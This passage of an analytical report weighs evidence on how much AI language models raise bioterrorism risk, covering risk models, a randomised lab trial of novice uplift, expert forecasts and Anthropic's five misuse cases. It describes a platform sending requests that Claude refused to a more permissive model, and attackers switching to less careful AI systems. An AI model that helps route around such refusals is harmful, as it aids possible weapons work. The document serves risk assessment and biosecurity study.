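If we use an attempt rate of one per billion for science graduates and others, and double it in the AI scenario as Righetti does, the baseline risk hardly changes, at 0.12%, because PhDs account for most of it. The risk after the AI capabilities arrive is only 0.28%, an increase of about 0.16 percentage points instead of almost one, and PhDs account for most of that risk too. The model's central claim, that helping novices would greatly increase the risk, therefore depends on an attempt rate well above the recorded one.

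Righetti has reason to use a rate above the recorded one, because police do not have to report every plot they stop and people who give up leave no trace. Public sources show about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a plant poison, but some specialists told him that the true number of people who intend to use it is more than thirty times as high. Terrorist methods also spread in waves, so the rate could jump after one widely reported attack. These arguments make a rate of 0.03 per million possible, but not more likely than 0.003. A developer that relies on the 1% result should know that it assumes the higher rate.

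### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti chose specialists who had published differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers read a draft with his reasoning, gave their own range for each input, and saw the result the model calculated from their answers. They could then replace this result with their own final estimate, and revise that estimate after reading a summary of the others' views.

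| | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk before | 0.15% | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Annual risk after | 1.05% | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year before | 2,000 | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year after | 14,000 | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers expected less from AI than Righetti did. The median specialist thought it would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with Righetti's 981,000. One reviewer doubted that AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker at all. Some considered raising the attempt rate in the AI scenario but decided this was too speculative.

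This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because all the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures before giving their own, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just read. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the superforecasters for the quality of their answers to the 2025 survey. Righetti co-authored that survey with Williams and colleagues and used it to set some of his inputs. He says he did not know its median of 0.3% when he arrived at 0.15%, but the survey and the model still rely partly on the same people's judgements.

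The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The uncertainty grew with each step, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths. One reviewer complained that errors compound in such a model: "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

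### Attackers who respond to defences

Risk analysts argued about models like this long before chatbots. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a much larger bioterrorism risk assessment. It represented an attack as a branching sequence of events, gave each branch a probability based on expert judgement, and ranked biological agents by expected harm. Engineers use the same method to estimate how often a nuclear reactor will fail.

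The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised against basing decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults. A central objection was that terrorists choose what to do. An attacker who finds one route blocked looks for another, whereas a valve does not fail more often because engineers have strengthened the pump next to it. Brown and Cox (2011) added in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* that attackers gather information before they act, including information about the defences.

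Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers can take either of two routes, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance, and that 80% of them have taken the first. Overall, 28% succeed. A model with fixed probabilities predicts that closing the first route will cut this to 4%, since only the one in five who use the second route can still succeed. But if everyone switches to the second route, 20% succeed, so the defence cuts the success rate by less than a third rather than the predicted six sevenths.

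The alternative is to model the attacker's decision. The defender moves first, expecting the attacker to see at least part of what she has done and choose his best option in response. Such a model has to specify what attackers want and know, which for lone individuals may be even harder to estimate than how often they attempt attacks. It may also assume too much rationality, since much of the research on lone terrorists finds that they plan badly.

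Righetti acknowledges the dispute and in response recommends keeping the model simple, explaining the reasoning in words, and including a range of expert opinion. He also allows for one kind of adaptation by doubling the attempt rate of science graduates when their chance of laboratory success rises elevenfold, which is a modest response. In his model, the risk after the AI capabilities arrive is 1.1% a year. It would be 5.3% if attempts in every group rose in proportion to the chance of success, and 0.7% if attempts did not rise at all.

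His own sensitivity tests show the same interaction. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million alone leaves the figure below 33,000. Making both changes raises it above 100,000. He concludes that ignoring such interactions could seriously underestimate the risk.

Adaptation can also lower the risk of an epidemic. Someone who gives up on a virus and builds a bomb may still kill people, but he no longer adds to the epidemic risk that the model estimates, so defences that discourage attempts do more to prevent epidemics than a fixed attempt rate would suggest. An attacker who is refused by one company's AI system and turns to a less careful competitor's still adds to that risk. The model can therefore show roughly how large the risk would be if AI reached a certain capability, but it is a poor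 guide to how much of that risk any single safeguard would remove.

### Beyond lone attackers

The estimates leave out states, terrorist organisations and any other group of more than five people. AI may improve these groups' chances less than a lone novice's, but they could do far more damage with whatever help they got. Righetti notes that a large release of anthrax over a city could kill as many people as a pandemic, and that this is probably beyond the means of lone individuals but not of a moderately funded group.

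The model also leaves out accidents, which he suggests may be one reason why his 0.15% is below the 0.3% in the 2025 survey. His lower death threshold raises his figure relative to the survey's, since he counts epidemics that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people and the survey does not. The model also holds the world's defences constant. If AI speeds up vaccine development or outbreak detection, fewer releases will become epidemics, and those that do will kill fewer people.

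Righetti suggests that the result is a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, but that holds only if the inputs for lone attackers are about right. With the attempt rate from his appendix, the risk that AI adds from lone attackers is about a sixth of his main estimate. The total for all attackers could then be lower than his main estimate, which covers only lone attackers.

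## The laboratory trial with novices and the forecasts of its result

Righetti had to estimate how many untrained people could make a virus in a laboratory, because no public study had measured it. In the summer of 2025 he helped run such a study with Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI affects laboratory biology. In this randomised trial, 153 novices, half of them with LLMs, spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them and to forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak. It later asked them whether the results had changed their minds.

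### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. The other group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help.

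Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus in cells. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

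| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The last row is the primary result, which Active Site specified before the trial began. The difference in that row was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences for the four tasks after the first. Cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the LLM group did significantly better at cell culture, with 80% succeeding against 62.5% in the other group. LLM users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

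The LLM group did better than the internet group at virus production and almost as well at DNA assembly, but slightly worse on the sequence as a whole. The percentages imply that about 14 LLM users produced the virus, of whom four also completed the other core tasks. In the internet group, about nine produced it and five completed the rest. With numbers this small, chance is enough to explain the difference.

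Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The count was higher for LLM users than for internet users at 21 of the 22 steps. LLMs therefore seem to have helped people get started and get further, but they did not help more people finish within eight weeks.

### What the null result rules out

Active Site chose the size of the trial using pilot tests, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the LLM group (about 31 people) would complete the core tasks. The largest errors were on the two harder tasks, DNA assembly and virus production. The pilots suggested that 58.5% of the internet group would complete DNA assembly and 42% would complete virus production, but only 18% and 12% did.

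So few participants succeeded that the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs may have done anything from cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17.5%). The lack of a significant difference therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

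To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence. The added precision comes from the many participants who succeeded at the two easier tasks, but it depends on assuming that LLMs' effects on easy and hard tasks are related. Active Site also chose this analysis after it became clear that completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

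How much a gain of 1.42 times per task matters over a long sequence depends on how many of the steps it applies to. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success, and argues that help with some of the steps leaves the total very low. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.42 at three of the seven steps, the total would rise from 0.8% to 2.2%, which supports her argument, but if it did so at all seven, the total would rise to 9%. Whether AI helps with every step, including those outside the laboratory, is therefore at least as important as how much it helps with any one of them.

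### Forecasts made before the result

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' medians were furthest from the result, the superforecasters' were nearest, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups stayed in the same order more than three quarters of the time. This is moderate evidence that virologists in general would overestimate such a result more than superforecasters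 would.

The virologists' error was mainly about novices. They seem to have thought that the work was much easier for a beginner than it is, perhaps because they do it every day. They didn't expect more from AI than the others did. Their medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.3, close to the estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence from Hong and colleagues' model, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This exercise is therefore not a reason to avoid asking virologists how much AI helps.

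The forecast was much further off for the LLM group than for the internet group. If LLM users had a 27% chance of success, about 21 of the 77 would be expected to complete the core tasks, and the probability of four or fewer doing so would be roughly one in a million. If internet users had a 12% chance, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. The overall median forecasts also imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. LLMs may therefore still double novices' chances, but the doubled rate would be much lower than forecast.

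### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the trial's result and asked them again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

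A fall of only a third in the risk might be reasonable, even though the success rate with LLMs was less than a fifth of what the median respondent had predicted. In Righetti's model, people with biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk before the assumed AI capabilities arrive, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about them. If nobody without a biology PhD could make a virus, the annual risk in the model would fall only from 0.16% to 0.12%. The outbreak that Parry and colleagues asked about could also start with a state programme or a laboratory accident, neither of which depends on what novices can do.

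Participants used models from the summer of 2025, while the forecast was for 2028. A respondent who expected AI to become much more useful in the laboratory by then could treat the trial as evidence about how useful it was in 2025 and change her forecast very little.

Besides succeeding in the laboratory, an attacker must want to cause an epidemic, obtain the materials, avoid arrest and release a virus that spreads. Respondents thought the trial's tasks were a good guide to whether novices could make an influenza virus. After the result, they lowered their estimates of novices' ability to complete the full process much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

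Some respondents had almost nothing to revise, because a quarter of the original forecasts were 0.005% or lower. Anyone who forecast so low presumably already thought that novices would fail or would rarely try.

The revision does not isolate the effect of the trial, because respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again and three months of other news had passed. Their second forecasts were much closer together than their first. Parry and colleagues interpret this as a sign that evidence builds consensus, but people often move towards a group's view simply because they have seen it.

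Respondents also forecast the risk of the outbreak under hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if only 5% of participants completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of LLM users and 5% of internet users did (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half of the participants did. Five times as much laboratory success therefore corresponded to a little over twice the forecast risk, and ten times as much to about four times the risk.

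Righetti's model gives a similar answer for the fivefold case. With everything else unchanged, multiplying the laboratory success rate by five for everyone except biology PhDs raises the annual risk from 0.16% to about 0.33%. The agreement is some evidence that the respondents were reasoning consistently, but it can't show that either estimate is correct, since both depend on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti's own scenario produces a much larger increase because he assumes that a striking trial result would also mean more help for PhDs and more attempts.

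After learning the result, respondents did not expect anything close to a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, with half of the 2030 answers between 8% and 15%. These forecasts may be too low. Participants in the 2025 survey had expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test in the 2030s, when it was only months away from doing so. Respondents had also just learned that they expected too much of AI in the laboratory, and they may have overcorrected.

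### Bad advice and better models

The novices in the trial may have failed because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that text conveys poorly. In that case, newer and better LLMs might not help much. But if the novices failed because the LLMs gave them bad advice, better ones could help a great deal.

There is evidence for both. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which suggests they needed to see how to do things. LLM users' confidence that the models were helping declined between the second week and the eighth, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But 40% of the LLM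 group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so many people did not use the models fully.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines how much of the failure such answers could explain. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, working at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with a planning stage that people can complete entirely on a computer.

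The original records showed that 56 of the 60 LLM users who reached this stage had asked for the right materials. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the manual work. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked, and the 12 who finished were 41% of that group.

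The 41% probably overstates what the others would have achieved with good advice, because people who arrive at a workable plan may also be more careful in the laboratory. If that rate did apply to all 60, about 25 people would have completed the task, which is 32% of the LLM group instead of 16%. If completion of the core sequence also doubled, it would reach about 10%, still far below the 27% that the median respondent predicted. Flaws in the plans would therefore explain part of the gap between the forecasts and the result, and the remaining tasks would explain the rest.

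Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems right for the planning stage, but nobody has shown how much the improvement would help people complete the laboratory work.

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but no results from a repeat appear to have been published by November 2026. Righetti argues in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that such trials should be run about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though he thinks later trials could be quicker. He also warns that a trial may underestimate what AI makes possible, since users need time to learn to use a model well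 and other companies need time to build tools around it.

### Other measurements of uplift

The earliest controlled studies tested planning and access to information. Peppin and colleagues describe two published in 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, that compared people who had an LLM and the internet with people who had only the internet. In RAND's study, judges scored the attack plans that teams wrote, and OpenAI tested biology PhDs and students on creating a biological threat. Neither study found a significant difference between the groups. The models they used are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

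Later studies took place either at a computer or at a laboratory bench. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to modify harmless bacteria. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists these studies and two by Anthropic, one in a laboratory and one testing its Claude Opus 4 model.

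| Study | People | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45, in 15 teams | Planning | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Planning and information | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Slightly better, but too few people to tell |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Not listed | Planning | 2.53 times the control group's score |
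| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory | 0.79 times the success rate on the core tasks |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because the participants used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the difference in results. LLMs made novices about four times as accurate on tasks done at a computer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but had no clear effect on whether they completed the core tasks in a laboratory. The nature of the work probably explains most of this difference, since a person can copy a correct answer from a screen but has to carry out a correct protocol by hand.

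The estimate of 4.16 is less certain than its interval suggests, because ten of the 57 novices alternated between working with and without LLMs instead of being assigned at random, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference. Novices with LLMs outperformed experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

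Even on computer-based tasks, LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while o3 alone scored 43.8%. The novices didn't get everything they could from the models, but practice or a better interface could reduce this problem without any improvement in the models.

Novices can still fail to produce a workable plan with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used one of two recent models, Reflection's Beam or a competitor's Kimi K3, to write plans for reconstructing a virus. Judges checked the plans for 14 elements needed for success in a laboratory. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The trial compared the two models only with each other, so it can't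 show whether either was better than the internet alone, and twenty people are too few to establish much. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

None of these studies reproduces the conditions of a real attack. A high score for a written plan means that experts consider it sound, but nobody has tried to carry it out. Questions answered at a computer test knowledge an attacker might need, but not the ability to do the physical work. The Active Site trial comes closest, but its participants had a stocked laboratory, worked on separate tasks they never had to combine, and produced a virus that cannot reproduce by itself and is easier to make than influenza. They did not have to buy anything, hide from anyone or release anything. The 5% to 7% who completed the core tasks is therefore not an estimate of the share of novices who could build a biological weapon.

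Other features of the trial made the tasks harder for participants than they would be for an attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks between sessions, but a determined attacker could continue for a year. Participants were also ordinary volunteers. An attacker who has chosen this kind of weapon might be more persistent and could have friends who know more biology.

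The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to make up for what they don't know, and that uplift may depend on how much a user already knows. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A biologist working outside her specialty could do both, so the novices' results may predict hers poorly. Righetti considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

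## Where biosecurity experts disagree

Experts who agree about most of the facts can still give very different estimates of the risk from AI. They usually differ on a few narrower questions, such as whether AI can replace laboratory experience, how many people would attempt an attack, and how bad an engineered pathogen could be. An expert can be sceptical of the risk on one of these questions and worried on another.

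### Whether AI can replace laboratory experience

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of state weapons programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even well-funded programmes struggled because the work depends on tacit knowledge. Teams hold much of this knowledge collectively, so a programme loses it when people leave, and secrecy makes it harder to pass on. On this view, a chatbot trained on documents can supply only what someone has written down.

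Peppin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the studies available in late 2024. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials, and concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* argues that this judgement soon became outdated. By April 2025, OpenAI had judged that its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. But that was an assessment of the models, not a measurement of anyone's success in a laboratory, and the later trial with novices found no significant benefit from models of that generation.

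SecureBio's researchers dispute how much of this knowledge really can't be put into words. An experienced virologist who identifies the likely cause of a failed experiment is using knowledge that no textbook contains, but she can still explain it. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of such problems, and the best models now outperform every virologist who has taken it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in January 2026 that he thinks the test refutes the claim that tacit knowledge would always stop people, though he granted that it can't measure manual skill.

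The blogger eurydicelives objects in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* that many obstacles in biology are physical, so better advice does not remove them. Equipment and materials are expensive, suppliers ask which laboratory a customer belongs to, and cells take time to grow. Beginners also don't know which questions to ask. Several steps fail more than 10% of the time, and each failure costs the attacker money and gives other people another chance to notice.

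Time matters because it lets people repeat failed steps. If a project has 20 steps and each fails 10% of the time, the chance of completing them all without a failure is 12%. If each failed step can be repeated once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 82%. AI advice on what went wrong would make the second attempt more useful. But someone who has to work in secret may be unable to make many second attempts, however good the advice.

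A reader of the essay replied that machines might eventually do most laboratory work with little human supervision. An attacker's lack of laboratory skill would then matter less, and preventing an attack would depend mainly on whether the owners of automated laboratories check their customers' requests.

The most informative study would be a trial in which novices use the newest models to attempt a harmless project from start to finish. A large rise in the share who finish would be strong evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. If that share stayed flat over several generations of models while scores on the virology test kept rising, SecureBio's researchers should conclude that the test measures a smaller part of the problem than they thought.

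### How many people would try

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He said that most people don't want to commit it, and that the few who do rarely have deep biological expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will give the skill to people who have the motive. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), quoted by Transformer, argues that AI will lend intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. If many of them have an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

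Manheim and Amodei can both be right, because Manheim is talking about the share of people who would try and Amodei about the number of people who would. Righetti's lower estimate for the average person is one attempt per billion people a year. If all of the world's roughly six billion adults were able to make a serious attempt, that rate would produce about six a year.

However, Amodei's conclusion depends on the project being "easy". Most people would give up on a project that took a year of frustrating laboratory work. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about tacit knowledge, the number of malicious people with access to AI matters much less.

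Transformer asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would choose a disease over a gun if he could. Past attackers' choices suggest he would not, but they are weak evidence because people choose among the weapons they think they can get. A stronger reason for doubt is that an epidemic is slow and spreads to people the attacker never meant to harm, so it is a poor weapon for someone with a grudge against a school or an ethnic group. It would suit someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, but such people are much rarer.

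Failed plots would be useful evidence. If police forces and AI companies began to find several cases a year in which untrained people used AI to pursue a contagious agent, Manheim would have reason to raise his estimate, even if none came close to success. Amodei would have reason to lower his estimate if police and companies looked carefully for another decade and found almost no such cases.

### The five cases that Anthropic reported

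AI companies can see some of this activity directly, but until recently they had published almost nothing about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its model Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | What Claude did | Reason for concern | Peaceful use |
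|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | Refused at first, later edited research documents | Aimed to make the virus more harmful, at a military institute | Vaccines and treatments |
| Avian influenza | Helped with planning and data analysis | Studied how the virus adapts to mammals | Early warning of dangerous natural strains |
| Orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Studied how the viruses evade immunity | The project set out to weaken a virus |
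| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Covered paralysing compounds | New painkillers |
| Toxins | Helped redesign them and write progress reports | The user asked for deliberately vague descriptions | New medicines |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) lists the cases as examples of people trying to use AI to do harm. The published evidence does not establish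 that the scientists were state-sponsored weapons developers or that they were trying to do harm.

The strongest argument for a hidden purpose is that the users concealed who they were, but concealment does little to distinguish weapons researchers from cancer researchers when both have to hide their location. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, sees a sign of a hidden agenda in the fact that the people behind the chikungunya case returned within days of losing their accounts. However, Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so anyone there who wanted to use it had to hide their location, whatever they were working on. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

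Two other details are more suspicious, though neither is conclusive. The user in the toxin case asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague, but scientists sometimes conceal unpublished work from rivals. The platform in the chikungunya case used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, but the platform's developer rather than the virologists set this up, apparently to keep customers happy.

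Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many and perhaps all of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature to learn how a virus causes disease. This is a fair account of why a scientist might do the work, but not of what her employer wants from it. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

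In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who says it would help to examine the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and any other sign that the country has an active weapons programme. Wain-Hobson would have less reason for suspicion if the groups openly published their results as vaccine research. Funding from a known weapons programme would make Andersen's reading hard to defend.

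The cases show that scientists with links to states want American AI models enough to break the rules to get them. They provide little evidence of how much the models helped. Anthropic judged that the help in the influenza case was mainly clerical, and the retired virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, saw nothing the researchers could not have done without AI. The cases cannot be used to estimate how many lone individuals would attempt an attack, because all five involved working scientists and Anthropic picked them as notable examples.

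### Novices or trained biologists

Moulange thinks AI companies are wrong to concentrate on novices. He and his colleagues distinguish novices, highly capable individuals such as biologists with doctorates, and groups at three levels of capability. In his view, AI helps most in the middle of this range, because novices fail even with good advice and the most capable groups need little of it. He says companies test novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit.

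His main evidence is a series of studies in which Anthropic gave PhD biologists weapons-related tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped them little, Claude Opus 4 helped noticeably, and Claude Opus 4.5 helped enough that their results almost reached the level Anthropic had set in advance as critical. The trend is striking, but Anthropic ran the studies itself, and the one on Claude Opus 4 scored plans instead of laboratory work.

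Wiblin thinks the chance of success rises with expertise along an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing).

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| Trained biologist | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Leading expert | 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points |

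The trained biologist's chance rises by far the most in percentage points, but the novice's chance almost triples, which is the largest relative gain. There are also many more novices. Which group adds more to the total risk depends on each group's size and how often its members attempt attacks.

With Righetti's inputs, the annual risk would rise by about 0.22 percentage points if AI tripled the odds of laboratory success in all three of his groups and changed nothing else. Biology PhDs would account for 63% of that increase. In his own scenario, science graduates account for most of the increase because he assumes that AI raises their success rate elevenfold and that of PhDs only twofold. Moulange's position follows if AI helps everyone to a similar degree, while the focus on novices makes sense if AI mainly removes a barrier that only they face.

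Eurydicelives objects that trained people could already attempt an attack without AI. They also work in laboratories where colleagues would notice unexplained orders and months of unexplained work. Moulange's example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, the anthrax specialist whom US investigators blamed for the 2001 letters. If Ivins did send them, his case shows that a skilled insider can turn to murder, but he needed no AI. Moulange's argument is stronger for biologists working outside their specialty, who could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

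Who benefits most from AI also depends on how difficult the task is. Moulange worries about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses, which human immune systems might fail to recognise. Most estimates put them at least ten years away. Wiblin suggests that AI could bring only a state programme close to making them, but that it might help even novices with the simplest chemical attacks.

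A single laboratory trial that included both novices and trained biologists working outside their fields would do much to settle this disagreement. If AI raised both groups' success rates by the same small amount, or helped novices more, Moulange should reconsider. If the trained group's success rate rose by several times as many percentage points as the novices' did, companies that test only novices should reconsider that practice.

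### AI-designed viruses and the worst possible harm

Unlike chatbots, biological design tools raise the worry that they could help make a pathogen worse than any that exists. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that the available tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, largely because the data to train such a tool did not exist.

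Six months later, scientists announced that they had used an AI model, Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They first trained the model further on the genomes of related bacteriophages, then built some of its designs in the laboratory. According to Moulange, the most unusual design differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. Some of the new viruses outperformed natural ones from the same family.

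Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, gives reasons for caution. Only 16 of the 285 genomes the scientists built worked, or 5.6%, and he asks whether that counts as a success at all. The scientists had 14,266 genomes from one group of bacterial viruses to learn from, but he says the available data would be minute for a question such as how an animal virus comes to spread between people.

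Changing 7% of a small virus's genome at random would almost never produce a working virus, whereas one working design in 18 attempts is a practical rate for a laboratory. But researchers can grow bacteriophages overnight in harmless bacteria and see at once which designs work. Nobody can test in the same way whether a virus spreads between people. The low success rate is therefore less reassuring than the shortage of data and the difficulty of testing.

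The experiment also fits the National Academies' conclusion better than it may seem to, because the scientists worked from a well-studied virus and its relatives. Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in his own engineering work, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent new ones from scratch or replace the supplies that a laboratory needs. In 2022, at best about one in a thousand proteins that scientists designed to attach to a target did so. By 2025, AI tools had raised the share to about half, so smaller teams can now attempt such projects because they have far fewer designs to test.

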